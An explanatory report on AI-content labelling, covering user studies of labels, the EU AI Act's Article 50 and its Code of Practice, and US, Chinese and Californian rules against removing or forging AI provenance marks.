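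Labels may have even less effect when a post makes an argument instead of showing an event. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people messages about four policies, including drug imports and salaries for college athletes. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that the messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost ten percentage points on average. Labeling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were, although most people believed the labels.

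This isn't necessarily a failure. An argument for paying college athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, so a reader who learns that AI wrote it has no strong reason to change her mind. But a viewer who learns that no camera took a picture of a riot has lost the reason to believe it.

### Labels that state a purpose

None of the labels described so far explains why the maker used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) reports that Li and Lu tested such explanations with AI-generated news images. People responded more favourably when told that the image protected somebody's privacy than when told that it saved money or shown only a simple disclaimer. Even so, they trusted the news organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs.

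People found the same tool more acceptable when they thought the publisher had a good reason to use it. This gives some support to Paul Melcher's view that purpose matters, at least to audiences. But the publisher supplied the reason, and readers have no way to check it. A newsroom that used the tool to save money could make it more acceptable to readers by claiming to protect its sources.

LeeYouk and Karahalios built a prototype social media feed where creators can mark which parts of an image they altered, name the technique, state its purpose and attach their prompts or source images. Viewers can inspect these details and the creator's record of earlier disclosures. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images about the conflict between the United States and Iran, viewers used the disclosures and records to judge trustworthiness. Viewers who thought well of a disclosure did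 not always trust what the image showed. The system also runs a detector, which can check whether somebody used AI but not whether the stated purpose is true.

Creators may not want to disclose at all. One told the researchers they had used generative fill to fit pictures to a magazine layout but had not mentioned it, partly because they worried an AI label would make people scroll past. Another regarded prompts as creative work that belonged to them, though one viewer valued prompts as a record of intent.

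Such worries have some basis. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite a series of 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They also cite a study of detailed disclosures in news articles. Readers said they preferred the detail, and it led them to check sources more often, but they trusted the news less and were less willing to subscribe. Disclosure can therefore put honest publishers at a disadvantage to dishonest ones.

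No label in these experiments certified the maker's intent. The closest were labels giving a purpose that the publisher or creator had declared. Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that different labels lead people to different conclusions about the intentions of the person who posted an image, but they did not ask viewers what they thought of that person.

### Who decides which posts mislead

Harm labels were easier to apply in these experiments than they would be on a platform, because the researchers used images that fact-checkers had already judged. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that establishing both origin and truth is much harder in practice, as Meta has found.

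In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the average rating of Carter's guilt was 2.18 for the genuine footage and 1.29 when the researchers had falsely warned people that it was a deepfake. A platform that mislabeled genuine footage as a deepfake would weaken real evidence, and a guilty person would have an incentive to encourage that mistake.

Process labels can be wrong as well. The German experiment included a picture of the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg in which somebody had changed a sign reading "Free Palestine" to an insult aimed at Israel. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that this may have been ordinary photo editing, in which case the picture should have been labeled "Misleading" rather than "AI-generated". Finding the original picture is enough to justify the harm label, whichever program the editor used.

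Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people in total, and the discussions show why a rule based on harm is hard to write. One participant did not care whether pictures of a dog, a pie or a car had labels, but wanted them on pictures of politicians and global events. Others worried about images that would upset only a few people. The participants could not settle where to draw the line, so most preferred to label every AI-generated image, though they disagreed about pictures only partly edited with AI.

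The researchers labelled every AI image shown to one group in their survey, and people in that group became less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images.

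## The EU's labelling duty under Article 50 of the AI Act

EU lawmakers had to decide where to draw the line, a question the focus groups could not settle. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the labelling rules in Article 50 began to apply two years later.

Article 50 places two duties for synthetic media on different parties. A provider, meaning a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, must make sure that software can recognise the system's output as AI-made. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses such a system professionally, must tell its audience when it publishes a "deep fake" or certain AI-written texts. If a newspaper generates a realistic picture of a protest, the company that supplies the image generator must add a hidden mark that software can detect, and the newspaper must add a visible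 label. The newspaper can't rely on the hidden mark, because readers would need special software to find it.

Terms such as "standard editing" are open to argument, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads them, with dozens of examples. The Commission approved the content on 20 July, two weeks before the duties began, but put off formal adoption until every language version was ready (European Commission, 2026). InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's EU documentation centre, dates publication in the Official Journal to 12 November. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

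### Marks that software can read

A provider must mark its system's output in a form that software can read and offer a way to detect the mark. It may use watermarks, signed metadata, logs or other techniques. The mark should show that AI made or changed the content without identifying the person who used the AI. The provider doesn't have to keep a file's full editing history, which Content Credentials can do.

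This duty starts from the tool. If Brian Walski combined his two frames by hand today, nobody would owe a mark.

Two exceptions narrow the duty based on the effect of the AI's changes. One covers AI that only assists with standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The other covers AI that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. In both cases the Commission asks whether a change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". "Intent" seems to refer to the content's message, not the editor's motive, because the factors the Commission lists for judging an alteration are the format, the type of media, the style and the changes themselves.

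The July text gives long lists of examples, some of which the table pairs up.

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar, or translating | Summarising, or rewriting in a way that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Noise reduction, sharpening and minor colour correction | Extreme changes to light or colour that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing, replacing or inserting people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
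| Blurring faces | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape | Combining images in a way that changes how they represent people or events |

Under this list, removing the dust spot from Matt Suess's landscape would not require a mark. It is reasonable for the Commission to be more lenient than the press codes, because it is deciding which files need a mark, not which photographs can be trusted as news.

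Some entries on the Commission's list of standard edits are still generous. The list includes deleting a background and colourising a black-and-white picture, though the software has to add colours that the original doesn't record. The general test of whether an edit changes the picture's meaning presumably still applies, so removing the hall behind a politician would need a mark if the news story was that the hall was empty.

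A harder problem is that software would have to apply the test, because the provider isn't present when somebody uses its program. The Commission requires a mark only on output that the program has substantially altered, so the program would have to distinguish removing a speck of dust from removing a police officer who matters to the story. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because a small badge may matter more than half the sky. Providers will probably find it easier to mark everything that generative fill touches, which the exceptions allow. Platforms that read the marks would then have to separate trivial edits from serious ones, which Meta failed to do when it labelled Suess's picture.

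The Commission also exempts some AI output from marking, including source code, image captions and messages between machines, because marking these would do little to protect people from deception. It allows a similar exemption for technical material that stays inside a company, such as engineering designs, if the company has safeguards against wider distribution.

### What makes a picture a deep fake

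The visible label requirement applies to deep fakes, which the Act defines as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". An image retouched without AI is therefore not a deep fake under the Act, however convincing it is.

The Commission reads "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist, so a generated politician who matches no real person can be a deep fake. It reasons that plausible inventions can mislead people too. Under this reading, the resemblance condition excludes little except things that could not plausibly exist. The reading is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might take a narrower view.

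The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-manipulated image of two real footballers in front of a building that resembles a stadium. Nothing in the example suggests that the image harms the players or was made to deceive. It is enough that viewers could mistake it for a photograph of a real scene. An AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, even though the tower exists and the picture may look as sharp as a photograph, because the Commission considers that such scenes have no potential to mislead.

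The condition about false appearance concerns effect, and it covers two mistakes a viewer might make. As the Commission explains it, truthfulness is about whether the facts in the picture are right, while authenticity is about whether the content is what it purports to be, including how it was made. A generated picture of a protest could show the right street, banners and number of police and still falsely appear authentic, because viewers would take it for a photograph. Paul Melcher's honest AI image of a real event would need a label for the same reason. The effect condition therefore adds little to the condition about the tool when AI has generated a realistic picture from scratch, but it adds more when AI has edited a real photograph.

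Whether a picture's appearance is false depends on who will see it and what they expect. The Commission tells deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to reach, rather than an average viewer. That includes children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead, and a false impression among them may be enough to make the appearance false. Deployers don't have to consider people outside their expected audience, such as strangers who later see a picture from a company newsletter. Cinema audiences don't expect the prairie behind an actor to be real, so an AI-generated prairie doesn't make the film a deep fake, but a digital replica of a dead actor probably does. An advertisement may show a real car in front of a generated landscape, as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car.

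Edits to the background of a photograph are harder to classify. In its guidelines, the Commission gives removing a passer-by as an example of an edit that may be too insignificant to create a deep fake, but warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images may be different if it goes beyond standard technical and editorial practice. The same deletion could therefore need a label in a newspaper but not in a holiday brochure. If Narciso Contreras had used AI to remove his colleague's video camera, the guidelines could support either requiring a label or not. The agency's rules forbade the edit, which suggests that it went beyond standard practice, but its director of photography thought that corner of the image had little news importance.

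The table applies both duties to versions of the protest photograph, assuming that a newspaper publishes each one.

| Version | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| AI noise reduction over the whole frame | No | No |
| Generative fill removes a dust spot | No | No |
| Generative fill removes a bystander | Only if this changes the meaning | Only if this affects how authentic or truthful the picture seems |
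| An editor removes a bystander by hand, without AI | No | No |
| Generative fill removes a police officer | Yes | Yes |
| The picture is untouched but carries a false date and place | No | No |
| A fully AI-generated scene, openly published as an illustration | Yes | Probably, though a clear enough notice would satisfy the duty |

Article 50 therefore doesn't require a label on a photo because someone removed a dust spot, as Meta's system wrongly did. But like Meta's policy on manipulated video, it doesn't cover the looped Biden clip, because that was edited without AI. It also doesn't cover false captions on authentic pictures.

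Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the first gap. Article 35 lists measures that the largest online platforms may take against risks to society, such as disinformation. One is to put prominent markings on generated or manipulated images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic or truthful. The wording is close to the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, but the European Commission points out that this measure applies whatever technology somebody used. A platform could rely on it to mark the Biden clip, but not the untouched protest photograph with the false date, because nobody generated or manipulated that picture.

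### Whether it matters what the publisher meant

The Commission states that content can be a deep fake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive. An advertiser who thought viewers would realise a celebrity was AI-generated must still label her. Conversely, an editor who tries to deceive viewers by using AI to erase the police from a protest scene, but removes only one of four officers, may not have to label the result if the edit hardly changes what viewers believe.

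This makes some cases much easier to decide. Meta's Oversight Board split over whether the owner of the page with the AI-generated monk intended to deceive followers. Authorities applying Article 50 would not need to settle that, only whether the owner was acting professionally, which the link to paid subscriptions suggests, and whether part of the likely audience could have believed the monk was real.

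But purpose does matter in other parts of the rule. The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, and the Commission's examples include individuals who spread deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as professional. A private person who posts a fake massacre to start a riot may therefore owe no label under the AI Act, while a small company that generates a cheerful video of its chief executive does. Other laws may punish the private person, who could hardly be expected to add a label anyway. Still, the exemption protects malicious private users as much as harmless ones, because it depends on whether the activity is private.

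Purpose also matters under Article 50's lighter rule for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, whose publishers need only disclose the AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission defines satirical works as ones "intended to criticise" society, politics, business or public figures through humour, and artistic works as ones created for the purpose of art. Its example is an AI-altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. Images of celebrities doing things they never did must carry the ordinary label if they have no satirical or similar purpose.

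Satire qualifies for the lighter rule only if it is evident to the people who see it, so a publisher's claim to have been joking is not enough. The Commission excludes anything potentially ambiguous and looks at signs such as exaggeration, the place of publication and what the audience expects there. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies. Meta did the reverse with the Scottish councillor, inferring the effect on viewers from the supposed joke.

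Article 50 still requires satirists to disclose their use of AI clearly, but it lets them choose a form of disclosure that suits the work and its audience. This is meant to address the concern of the federal judge who ruled for Christopher Kohls in California, who thought that a compulsory disclaimer would ruin a parody. The approach may work for a film with credits, but it is harder to see how a short parody clip could include a clear disclosure without affecting the joke.

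The authorities directly consider whether someone acted deliberately only when they decide whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. They weigh whether the breach was negligent or intentional, along with its gravity, duration and consequences, and how far the company cooperated. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

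A forger and a careless advertiser can therefore break the same rule and receive very different fines. American research-misconduct investigators, by contrast, can't make a finding unless they prove at least recklessness. EU authorities can apply a strict test for the breach and still adjust the penalty, unlike the Associated Press in the Contreras case.

India's 2026 rules on synthetic media reportedly give motive a larger role by exempting good-faith editing. If good faith alone were enough, the exemption would cover the editor who sincerely thought the bystander unimportant, and someone would have to judge that sincerity. If the edit also had to leave the picture's meaning unchanged, the exemption would be much closer to the EU's exception for standard editing, because that requirement would already exclude most bad-faith edits.

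### Text that an editor has checked

The rule for text is looser. A deployer must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission takes this phrase to cover politics, health, justice, consumer safety and much else. The rule covers an AI-generated storm warning from a weather service and an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. It does not cover an AI-generated fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

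Even then, the publisher doesn't have to label the text if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The exemption lapses if somebody uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The public should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

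This is a process-based rule that depends on whether a text was checked rather than on how it was written. An accurate AI article needs a label if nobody has reviewed it, but a reviewed one doesn't, even if the editor missed a mistake. That seems fair, since readers of the reviewed article can hold someone responsible. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale want disclosures to identify who checked the result. The exemption gives publishers a reason to have someone check it, but doesn't require them to describe the check.

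Pictures have no such exemption. A newspaper must label a realistic AI-generated protest scene even if its editors have verified every detail. This difference fits Magnus's argument about cameras, because an editor can check an article's claims against other sources, but checking a generated picture doesn't make it a record of the event.

### The Code of Practice and its icons

Neither the Act nor the guidelines prescribe particular marks or labels. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, contains practical instructions for publishers and AI companies. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. Signing is voluntary, and companies may comply with Article 50 by other means. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission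 and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. The authorities will check whether signatories have followed the Code, while companies that have not signed can expect more questions about their methods.

Under the Code, most AI-generated files need two layers of marking, which PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, describes as signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Young and colleagues recommended much the same combination. One layer is enough in a few cases, such as when an AI system's output never leaves a physical product. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The drafters accepted that watermarks are less reliable at around that length than in longer passages.

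Providers who sign must also let people check for the marks for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge those who make very heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and public authorities always get free access. The provider must delete each file as soon as the check is complete. For text, it may restrict the detector to verified experts.

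By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work with one another's systems, through a shared service or other agreed means. This may matter more to the public than the second layer of marking, because platforms in Indicator's audit missed marks from some companies' tools.

For the visible label, the Code offers three optional icons:

- "AI GENERATED", for content that AI has made entirely.
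- "AI MODIFIED", for content that AI has partly changed.
- "AI" alone, which the publisher can supplement with its own words or an interactive layer.

In tests with users in several member states, people noticed and understood the icon better when it came with a word such as "modified" than when it appeared alone. The label should be part of the picture itself, where nothing covers it, and viewers should see it no later than they see the content. On text, it belongs near the headline or in the publication details. A clip shared from a longer video should keep the label.

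The European Commission also warns that information hidden under layers of menus does not count as clear. A newspaper that used AI to remove the police officer therefore could not rely on a notice like the one in Meta's options menu. It would need its own label, or a platform tool that displays a label openly.

Both worded icons are process labels, even though the duty to use one depends partly on the alteration's effect. A newspaper doesn't have to add a visible label for removing a dust spot, but if it has to add one because a police officer was removed from a photo, readers can't tell that from "AI MODIFIED". The openly published illustration and a malicious forgery would both carry "AI GENERATED". Judging by the five-country survey of label terms, people would probably take "AI MODIFIED" to describe the tool used.

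### Start dates and early evidence

The duties did not all begin on the same day.

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deep fakes and unreviewed public-interest text, and providers must mark the output of new AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems already on the market before 2 August |

The later date comes from an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. Nobody has to go back and label a deep fake made before 2 August. The rule for text is different, so an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if the publisher released it unreviewed in September.

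Providers had made some progress before the deadline. The test files for *Drowning in AI Slop* contained signed C2PA data, which resembles one of the two layers in the Code. That doesn't show whether the files also had a watermark or whether the data survived an upload.

Visible labels looked much rarer, both in that study and in Indicator's audit. Their figures are a useful baseline, but they don't measure compliance with Article 50, because they describe what platforms did, and a platform that only hosts a deep fake isn't its deployer. The European Commission encourages platforms to keep and display labels, but it can't fine them under the AI Act for failing to label a user's picture unless the platform is also a provider or deployer.

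An unlabelled deep fake in a feed isn't necessarily a breach by the person who posted it. That person may have made it for personal reasons or before August, or someone else may have made it. To count breaches, researchers would need to know who used the AI system, when, and in what capacity, and a sample of posts seldom shows any of this. The authorities can find out more because they may request information from companies, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. But they can do little about a publisher they can't identify, and anonymous publishers are probably the least likely to label their work.

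## Rules against removing or forging AI marks

Article 50 binds the companies that supply AI systems and the people who publish with them professionally. It does not forbid anyone else from removing an AI system's mark. Lawmakers who want to forbid that must decide whether removing a mark is wrong in itself or only when it helps to deceive someone.

There is a case for banning the removal of AI marks whatever the intent. A mark is useful only if people can rely on it staying in place, and the person who removes it may not be the one who deceives. A stripped file can pass through many accounts and mislead somebody months later. But software constantly strips marks, usually without anyone intending it. In a 2015 test of 15 social media sites, seven, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, did not keep the data that cameras write into photographs. A flat ban could make offenders of millions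 of people who have only posted a picture.

### Two models in US copyright law

Congress added both kinds of rule to copyright law in 1998, long before anyone needed a rule for AI marks. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1201*, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. The ban doesn't depend on motive, so someone who breaks the encryption only to watch the film at home still breaks the rule unless an exception applies. Exceptions include encryption research, security testing and some ways of protecting personal information, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years.

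Section 1201 also bans supplying circumvention tools. A product is illegal if its makers designed it primarily for circumvention, it has little other commercial use, or its seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. The ban therefore doesn't cover general-purpose software that someone misuses.

Section 1202(b) protects information about a work, such as its title, author, owner and terms of use. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202*, a person who removes this information breaks the law only if she did so intentionally and without authority, and knew that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" or, in a civil case, had reasonable grounds to know it. Someone who passes on a work after another person has removed the information breaks the law only if she knows about the removal and meets the same condition about infringement.

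Supplying false copyright information is harder to prove, because section 1202(a) requires an actual intent to help or hide infringement.

Neither section does much to protect AI marks. A watermark doesn't restrict access, so removing it doesn't bypass an access control, and "made with AI" is not one of the listed kinds of copyright information. But the two sections are examples of a strict rule and a knowledge-based rule that Congress has enacted and courts have had time to test.

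### The house photographs that lost their metadata

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents and kept the copyright. The agents uploaded the pictures to property databases that ran on CoreLogic software, which shrank each picture to save space. The resizing code could not read or write camera metadata, so the smaller copies lost any copyright details stored there. The photographers sued CoreLogic in 2014 under section 1202(b).

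A federal appeals court ruled for CoreLogic in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). Judge Marsha Berzon left open whether losing data in this way counts as removing it intentionally, because the photographers had not met the separate condition about infringement. They argued that without the metadata they had lost a way of identifying stolen copies. Berzon replied that this is true whenever anybody removes copyright information, so if it were enough, the infringement condition would add nothing. A plaintiff must show that infringement is likely to follow, but need not show that it is certain, and can do so by pointing to a past pattern, for instance.

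Stevens and Vandel had no such evidence. Neither had ever used metadata to catch a copier. Vandel learned of two unauthorised uses only because the agent who hired him noticed them. Besides, as Berzon pointed out, a copier who wants to avoid detection can strip the metadata himself.

The history of the rule supports her reading. Section 1202 implements a 1996 treaty, and an early draft of that treaty would have banned any knowing removal without authority. Delegates asked for a link to infringement, so the drafters dropped that version and added the words that Congress later adopted.

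The ruling awkwardly made what CoreLogic could be expected to foresee depend on the photographers' own habits, so people who never check their metadata get less protection for it. This would matter less with AI marks. Platforms read the marks and use them to attach labels, so someone who strips a mark just before uploading a picture can predict that the picture will probably go unlabeled. If a legislature copied section 1202(b) and replaced "infringement" with "deception", prosecutors would often find the second condition easier to prove than Stevens and Vandel did.

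### Rules written for AI marks

China has the broadest rule in force. Under the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in English in the AGORA database of AI laws, AI labels may not be "maliciously deleted, altered, fabricated, or concealed" by anyone. The measures also ban supplying tools or services for doing so, and harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. They took effect on 1 September 2025 and don't define "maliciously".

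The measures also let a user ask an AI company for a copy of a picture without the visible label. The company may supply it if its terms explain the user's duties and it keeps a log for at least six months. In questions and answers published with the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) says the user must still declare the AI content and label it before showing it to the public.

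California's AB 853, which amended the state's AI Transparency Act, forbids a large online platform to "knowingly strip any system provenance data", as far as that is technically feasible, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The ban also covers digital signatures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties on large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025), which assessed the bill shortly before it became law, says the bill also barred sites that host generative AI systems from offering tools designed to remove disclosures.

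The California Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), as amended in April, would extend the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform. It would also let platforms provide the data separately. CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state bills, says the data would have to come in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. This would guard against forgery, since someone could otherwise attach a genuine record to a fake.

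In the EU, the rules on removal are in the European Commission's Code of Practice, which only signatories have to follow. It commits AI companies to keep, where feasible, any metadata marks they find on files that users feed into their systems. Their terms of use must prohibit users and third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with such marks, though providers of open-source systems need only mention this as good practice. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. The code only encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

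| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1201, in force | Bypassing access controls, or supplying tools for it | None for the act itself | Research, security testing, some privacy protection and others | Actual losses and profits, or $200 to $2,500 per act or device |
| US section 1202(b), in force | Removing copyright information, or distributing works without it | Intent or knowledge, plus knowledge or reasonable grounds to know that it will aid infringement | Law enforcement, some broadcasters | Actual losses and profits, or $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
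| China's labelling measures, in force | Removing, altering, forging or hiding AI labels, supplying tools for it, or harming others by improper labelling | Malice, except for improper labelling | None listed | Left to other laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act, platform duties from January 2027 | Large platforms stripping provenance data or signatures | Knowledge | Where keeping the data is not technically feasible | $5,000 per violation, and legal fees |
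| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Signatories removing metadata marks or supplying tools to defeat marks | Intent | Good-faith processing, security audits, research | None in the Code for users |

Under either US section, a court can reduce or cancel damages if the violator had no reason to think she was breaking the law, and can triple them for a repeat violation within three years.

Under the EU approach, people who remove marks face almost no consequences. An AI company can close their accounts for breaking its terms, but the Code does not make signatories responsible for what other people do. The law firm Slaughter and May finds that the Code offers "limited comfort" about what happens to marks once content spreads across platforms.

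China's authorities have penalised many accounts over AI content, but their totals don't show how many people had tampered with a label. In February 2026 they penalised 13,421 accounts and took down more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, as TechNode (2026) reported. In April they punished three platforms for labelling failures, with measures ranging from inquiries to warnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). By September a wider campaign had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, but its targets included violent content and the impersonation of real people, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

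### Four people who change a mark

| Person | US section 1202 | China | California, from January 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user whose upload strips the metadata without her knowledge | No breach | No breach, without malice | The platform may be liable | No breach by the user |
| A witness who removes location data for safety | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A seller who hides that a picture is AI-made | No breach, unless it helps infringement | Breach | No breach by the seller | Breaks the AI company's terms |
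| Someone who forges an AI mark onto a genuine photograph | No breach, unless meant to help infringement | Breach | No breach | Doubtful |

The user would not be liable under any knowledge-based rule. Only a rule modelled on section 1201 would make her liable, and it would need a provision for innocent violators to excuse her after someone had already accused her.

California puts the duty on platforms, which can change their software and know, or can easily find out, what it does to files. Within a few months of receiving the photographers' complaint, CoreLogic rewrote its software to keep camera metadata, although installing the new version everywhere took longer. The word "knowingly" may still cause trouble, because a company can argue that it never checked what its image-shrinking code removed. A written complaint would defeat that argument, much as a warning helps to show that a researcher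 acted recklessly.

A witness films soldiers beating a prisoner and deletes the record of where she was standing, because it would lead them to her home. Her video is genuine, so it has no AI mark to remove, and rules on AI marks don't apply to her. Section 1201's privacy exception wouldn't have helped her much if she had needed it, because it is written for audiences rather than people who film. It protects people from technology that collects information about their online activities when they try to open a work.

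Her main difficulty is technical. If the location is inside the signed part of the record, deleting it breaks the signature and makes her evidence look tampered with. If the location is outside, as on Google's Pixel 10 Pro, she can delete it without breaking the signature, but someone else can insert a false one. A ban on altering provenance data would make her position worse, because deleting the location, a sensible precaution, would become an offence.

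While experts were drafting the EU Code, WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, objected that the draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely used method. It did not think general data protection law was enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record. The final Code partly addresses this by encouraging companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata and, where a user asks to include it, to store it apart from the AI mark. A user who had disguised a bystander's face with AI could then delete the private information from her video and keep the mark.

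The seller is the easiest of the four to find. In June 2026 Yin Jielin (2026), a reporter for the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms under an invented brand name. The platforms labelled the pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes. Yin then bought tools advertised as removing such labels, most of which cost between 1 and 10 yuan, and posted treated copies, which were not labelled. Within days the brand had followers, one person had asked how to buy the earrings, and another had proposed a business deal.

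Section 1202 wouldn't apply to this seller, because he deceives customers and no copyright owner has lost anything. China's measures do apply, and would even if he had left the mark in place, because they require users to declare AI content when they post it. Article 50 has a similar effect in the EU. If he sells professionally and his picture would pass for a photograph of real earrings, he must label it visibly, and the authorities don't need to establish what happened to the hidden mark. For ordinary commercial deception, then, the law can rely mainly on a duty to disclose. Proof that the seller paid to have the mark removed is still useful because it makes an honest oversight hard to believe, just as a rotated duplicate in a research figure is more suspicious than a plain one.

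The motive is not always this clear. A seller whose earrings exist, and look exactly like the generated picture, might remove the mark only because customers scroll past anything labelled AI. It is unclear whether this is malicious under the Chinese measures, since he has deceived people about the picture but not about the earrings.

The people who sell the tools are much easier to judge. Those in Yin's investigation advertised that treated pictures were guaranteed to pass a platform's checks, which makes their purpose plain. A Shenzhen lawyer, Chen Qiugu, told Yin that selling such a tool directly violates the measures. Such a tool would probably also fail the marketing part of the section 1201 test, if that section covered AI marks. A program that shrinks pictures for websites may remove the same marks without anyone having designed or sold it for that purpose. Rules against tools can therefore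 judge intent by how the tools are advertised.

People who forge AI marks do the most damage and face the least legal risk outside China. A forger might put an AI mark on a real photograph of police violence, and a platform would then tell everyone who sees it that the picture is AI-made. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and regard attacks on visible marks as inevitable. Most Western rules are designed to stop AI content from passing as real. California's platform rule forbids stripping data, which the forger hasn't done. The EU Code's required terms prohibit "tampering with" metadata marks, but it is doubtful that adding a mark to a file that never had one counts as tampering, and the forger may never have agreed to any company's terms. Section 1202(a) punishes false information, but only if the forger meant to help or conceal infringement, whereas this forger wanted to discredit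 a photographer.

The Chinese ban on malicious fabrication covers him. But he can get the same result without forging anything, by making the trivial generative-fill edit that Young and colleagues describe. That edit leaves a true AI mark, so a ban on false marks doesn't cover it. The Chinese clause on harming others through improper labelling might, though it is hard to call an accurate label improper without asking what he intended.

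A person can also falsely claim that a real video is AI-generated without forging a mark. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes a man in Yangzhou who claimed that a company's official video of a car drifting was AI-generated. As far as the report shows, he forged no mark. Police treated the claim as a false rumour that damaged the company. That seems right, since the harm comes from what people wrongly believe about the video, and a forged mark is only one way to make them believe it. Forging a mark is particularly effective, however, because viewers may trust a platform's label more than a stranger's post.

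False marks of authenticity make synthetic media look genuine, as when a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated picture. Rules that protect only AI labels don't cover such marks.

### Disguising AI-written text

Some services rewrite AI prose so that detectors classify it as human-written. Most laws on marks barely apply to these services, because much AI text has no mark to remove. China does not require hidden marks in text, which its regulator considers technically difficult and possibly costly. The EU Code requires signatories to watermark longer passages and forbids them to offer tools meant to defeat the marks, but this ban may not cover an ordinary rewriting function, which has many other uses.

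Publishers mostly forbid failing to disclose AI use, rather than removing the marks of it. The Journal of Cell Biology's disclosure rule is one example. Germani and Spitale cite a proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues with three conditions for using language models in research: a person checks the text, people contribute substantially to the work, and the authors acknowledge the help. Under rules like these, an author who hides AI use breaks the rule whether or not she pays someone to disguise it. The rewriting matters as evidence because it makes the failure to disclose hard to explain as forgetfulness.

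Trying to get past a detector is weaker evidence of intent to deceive than it looks, because detectors make mistakes and an honest writer may also want to avoid them. Young and colleagues say that text watermarks may not be robust enough for many uses and can produce high error rates. The EU Code lets companies keep text detectors from the public for the same reason, but its list of verified experts includes educational institutions, so a university could still use them.

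Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written against the rules. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will flag 800 guilty students and 180 innocent ones, so about 18% of the accused are innocent. If half of the cheating students use a rewriting service that always works, the detector flags only 400 guilty students but the same 180 innocent ones, so the innocent share rises to about 31%. These numbers are hypothetical, but evasion would make the remaining accusations less reliable with other numbers too, which harms the students who didn't evade.

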